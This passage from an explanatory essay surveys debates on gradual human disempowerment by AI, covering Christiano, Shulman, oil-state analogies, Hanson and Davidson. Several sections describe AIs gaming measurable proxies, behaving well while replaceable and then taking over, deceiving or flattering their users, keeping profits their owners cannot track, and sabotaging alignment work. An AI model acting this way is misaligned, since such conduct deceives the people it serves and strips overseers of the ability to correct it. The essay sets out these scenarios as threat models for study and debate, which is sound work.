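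Christiano had described a similar process in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first part of his story, AIs become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, which often differ slightly from what people want. A police force might ask an AI to reduce reported crime. The AI could prevent crimes, but it could also discourage victims from reporting them, and trial and error will find whichever method lowers reported crime the most. Investors might own ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their AI advisers merely persuade them that they are succeeding.

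People notice some of these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to correct without using more AI, which has the same fault. Meanwhile, people get richer, so even experts disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

In the second part, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever scores well, so an AI that wants influence has a reason to score well. Such AIs earn money and give sensible advice while humans can still replace them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack makes many automated systems fail at once. If people depend on those systems too much to recover, the AIs no longer gain anything by behaving well, and a general's orders, for example, might have no effect.

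Conflicts over AI could therefore begin like past human conflicts and still end differently. Someone living through the early stage would see lobbying, fraud and misleading statistics, much as Hanson might predict, and could reasonably conclude that the sudden-takeover view was wrong. Handling small failures well could even make matters worse by preventing the medium-sized disasters that would frighten people into a larger response.

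Shulman complained in the comments that the story misled readers. An article in Vox had presented it as a takeover without robot armies, although AIs would end up controlling any army that mattered. Christiano agreed about the armies and conceded that the slow part might look brief to an onlooker. He wrote that if AIs were rebuilding the solar system in 2050, it's not clear anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He guessed that a robot takeover might follow about a year after things went wrong, well within the four-year doubling of output he uses to define a slow takeoff.

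Shulman also doubted that the world could stay halfway between control and disaster. If AIs were fairly well aligned, people would use them to build better ones and undo the damage. If people could no longer undo it, they would lose nearly everything. He could imagine a mixed result only across countries, for example if AIs took over the United States and China while Japan kept control of its AIs. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

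### What oil states suggest

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, use oil states to predict how AI would affect politics. A government funded by income tax gains from good schools, honest courts and healthy workers because these raise tax revenue. Oil states get most of their money from oil rather than their citizens' work, so they need only enough workers to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government and large company the same incentives as an oil state.

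Drago and Laine expect the change to begin in offices. Firms would stop hiring junior staff, then lay off people further up, until a few boards replaced the chief executive with AI. They don't think a lasting preference for human workers would help much. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but a state that no longer needs educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine's own examples show that oil doesn't determine what a government does. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who think rulers such as Oman's spent money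 on their people because they feared a revolt. Norway, which did better still, was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Political scientists have studied this "resource curse" for decades. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and found strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully transitioned to democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found that oil was bad for democracy.

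However, Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found no link between natural resources and authoritarianism. Andersen and Ross reanalyzed their data in *The big oil change* (2014) and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. They attributed the change to governments in developing countries starting to take the oil profits for themselves. If so, AI would have a similar effect only where the state could collect much of the money AI made.

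In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson write that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, though they too find substantial evidence that oil stabilises autocracies. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they find that oil has not transformed Guyana's politics as the theory predicts, although the country has produced oil only since 2019.

The comparison is therefore a fairly good reason to worry about countries that are already autocracies when AI replaces their workers, but a weak reason to expect democracies to collapse, since Ross's results for them were mixed. Rich democracies also spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have stopped working, although pensioners can vote for this spending and workers expect to benefit from it later.

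AI could be worse than oil in several ways. It doesn't run out, so a government would have less reason to prepare for life without it. Oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, but Drago and Laine expect AI to replace them. They also think drones and automated surveillance could defeat the kind of revolt that Oman's rulers feared.

Oil money, however, has strengthened whoever controlled it, and no ruler has ever lost power to the oil itself. This history therefore better supports a forecast that a few people will dominate the rest than one that everybody will lose control.

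### Would people notice and stop it?

Davidson, who co-wrote the work on AI-enabled coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people should have time to object if the change takes years. A coup might be over before anyone could respond, but people could study a gradual loss of influence as it developed and use powerful AI to help reverse it. He concludes that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

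Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, credits such forecasts with covering politics, economics and culture, but thinks they underestimate how much people would organise and fight back. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but no resistance that slows the process. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause social upheaval in the same way, possibly before the AI exists. Voters have already blocked data centres, which shows that people can organise early.

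If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment could turn into an ordinary political conflict, or a violent one. But resistance can fail. Christiano expected popular reform movements, mostly aimed at the wrong targets, and thought a country that really slowed down would soon fall behind economically and militarily. Waiting is also risky because people's leverage shrinks as the process continues. Once people do only 5% of the work, a general strike can no longer stop the country. So Davidson's advice depends on people recognising the problem while they can still withhold something that matters.

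### Could people live on what they own?

Hanson has long proposed that humans could retire. In an argument from 2009 that Mohseni summarises, humans and AIs would accept the same law, and humans would live on income from their property. Humans would not need jobs, and AIs would not need to care about them. In Quillette, Hanson added that people who own little, or a benefactor, could buy insurance that paid out if AI suddenly took most jobs. A worldwide portfolio of assets such as computer hardware, energy and land would fund the payouts. He thought this would be cheaper and more reliable than a basic income paid from local taxes, because AI's profits might go to only a few countries.

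Davidson agrees that losing wages need not mean losing wealth. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition among copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax what the AIs still earn. He expects the shift of income to capital owners to make a few people extremely rich, because most people own little capital. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to 90% of shares.

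Hanson's insurance would help more after a sudden change than after a gradual one. If AI took 3% of jobs each year for 25 years, most people would lose their work, but no single event would clearly trigger a payment. A policy that paid according to the total number of jobs lost could fix this, but it would cost more.

Kulveit replied to Davidson that property depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson pointed out that this is already true. But people who live entirely on savings can't fall back on a wage if they lose them, as a worker can. Another reply, from 2025, was that most Americans and Canadians could not legally invest in leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were then private. Anthropic's public share offering in November 2026 weakens that objection, though people who bought shares then had missed the company's earlier growth.

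Hanson accepts that AIs might slowly become richer than humans even if everyone obeyed the law. They might be more patient or more productive, or they might keep some of the profits when their owners couldn't follow what they were doing, as human managers sometimes do. Suppose AIs begin with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 30% a year while human wealth grows 10%. After 28 years, AIs own about half of all wealth, and humans are 14 times as rich as when they started. Hanson thinks humans could live well in such a world, though they might no longer run it. Kulveit and colleagues would count this outcome as disempowerment.

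Even a peaceful bargain could leave people worse off than before AI if land and energy prices rise faster than human incomes.

Legal ownership may also bring less control than it seems to. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name, although the King has almost no say over it. A commenter answered that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament defeated Charles I in war and had him executed, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. This is a good objection to the idea that rulers drift out of power without noticing. It suggests that at least some people would fight to keep control, and that in the first countries where people lose it, the loss might look more like a conventional takeover.

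### Could aligned AIs warn and represent people?

Davidson's main objection is that aligned AIs would tell people what was happening. Everyone could have an AI that understood politics, explained which policies would harm them and argued for their interests. The leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would have such advisers too. He doubts that a few dozen powerful people would keep competing until they all lost control, when they could see it coming and their AIs could help them reach an agreement. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

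Kulveit answered that it matters whom the AIs are aligned with. If a ministry's AI serves the ministry, it may protect the ministry's budget and rules against the minister. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. Davidson asked why the officials in charge would not notice such an AI and change its goals. The officials might well do so, but then most citizens would depend on what those officials wanted, which is what Davidson fears.

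People might also prefer not to hear the warnings. Davidson tried to build the most convincing case against his own view. In his scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies, and hundreds of others adapt their models for customers. Users choose AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Many come to believe that AIs deserve to spend resources on whatever they like. A minority pay for truthful AIs, but these people are slower to use AI or start companies, so their share of the world's wealth falls. Davidson found this more plausible than he had expected, although it requires AIs to stay somewhat misaligned. He thought that millions of AIs working on alignment for years would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

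### Early signs

Labour's share of income is one of the few parts of this argument that economists already measure. In American business outside farming, workers usually received more than 60% of output in the second half of the 20th century. In the third quarter of 2025 they received 53.8%, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so AI can't be the main cause. The International Labour Organization estimates that the worldwide share fell by only 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, to a little over 52%.

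Workers can get richer even as labour's share of national income falls. If national income grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 54% to 20%, total wages would be 3.7 times as high. But a government that taxed all income equally would then get only a fifth of its revenue from work, down from more than half. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would see a rise in the corporate tax share towards those oil figures as a sign that AI had begun to make governments less dependent on their citizens.

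There is less evidence about how much officials rely on AI. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The councillors could still have repealed the law. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI for a second opinion. A month later, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and responsibility for public procurement. These cases show that governments are using AI, but not how often officials follow its advice against their own judgement.
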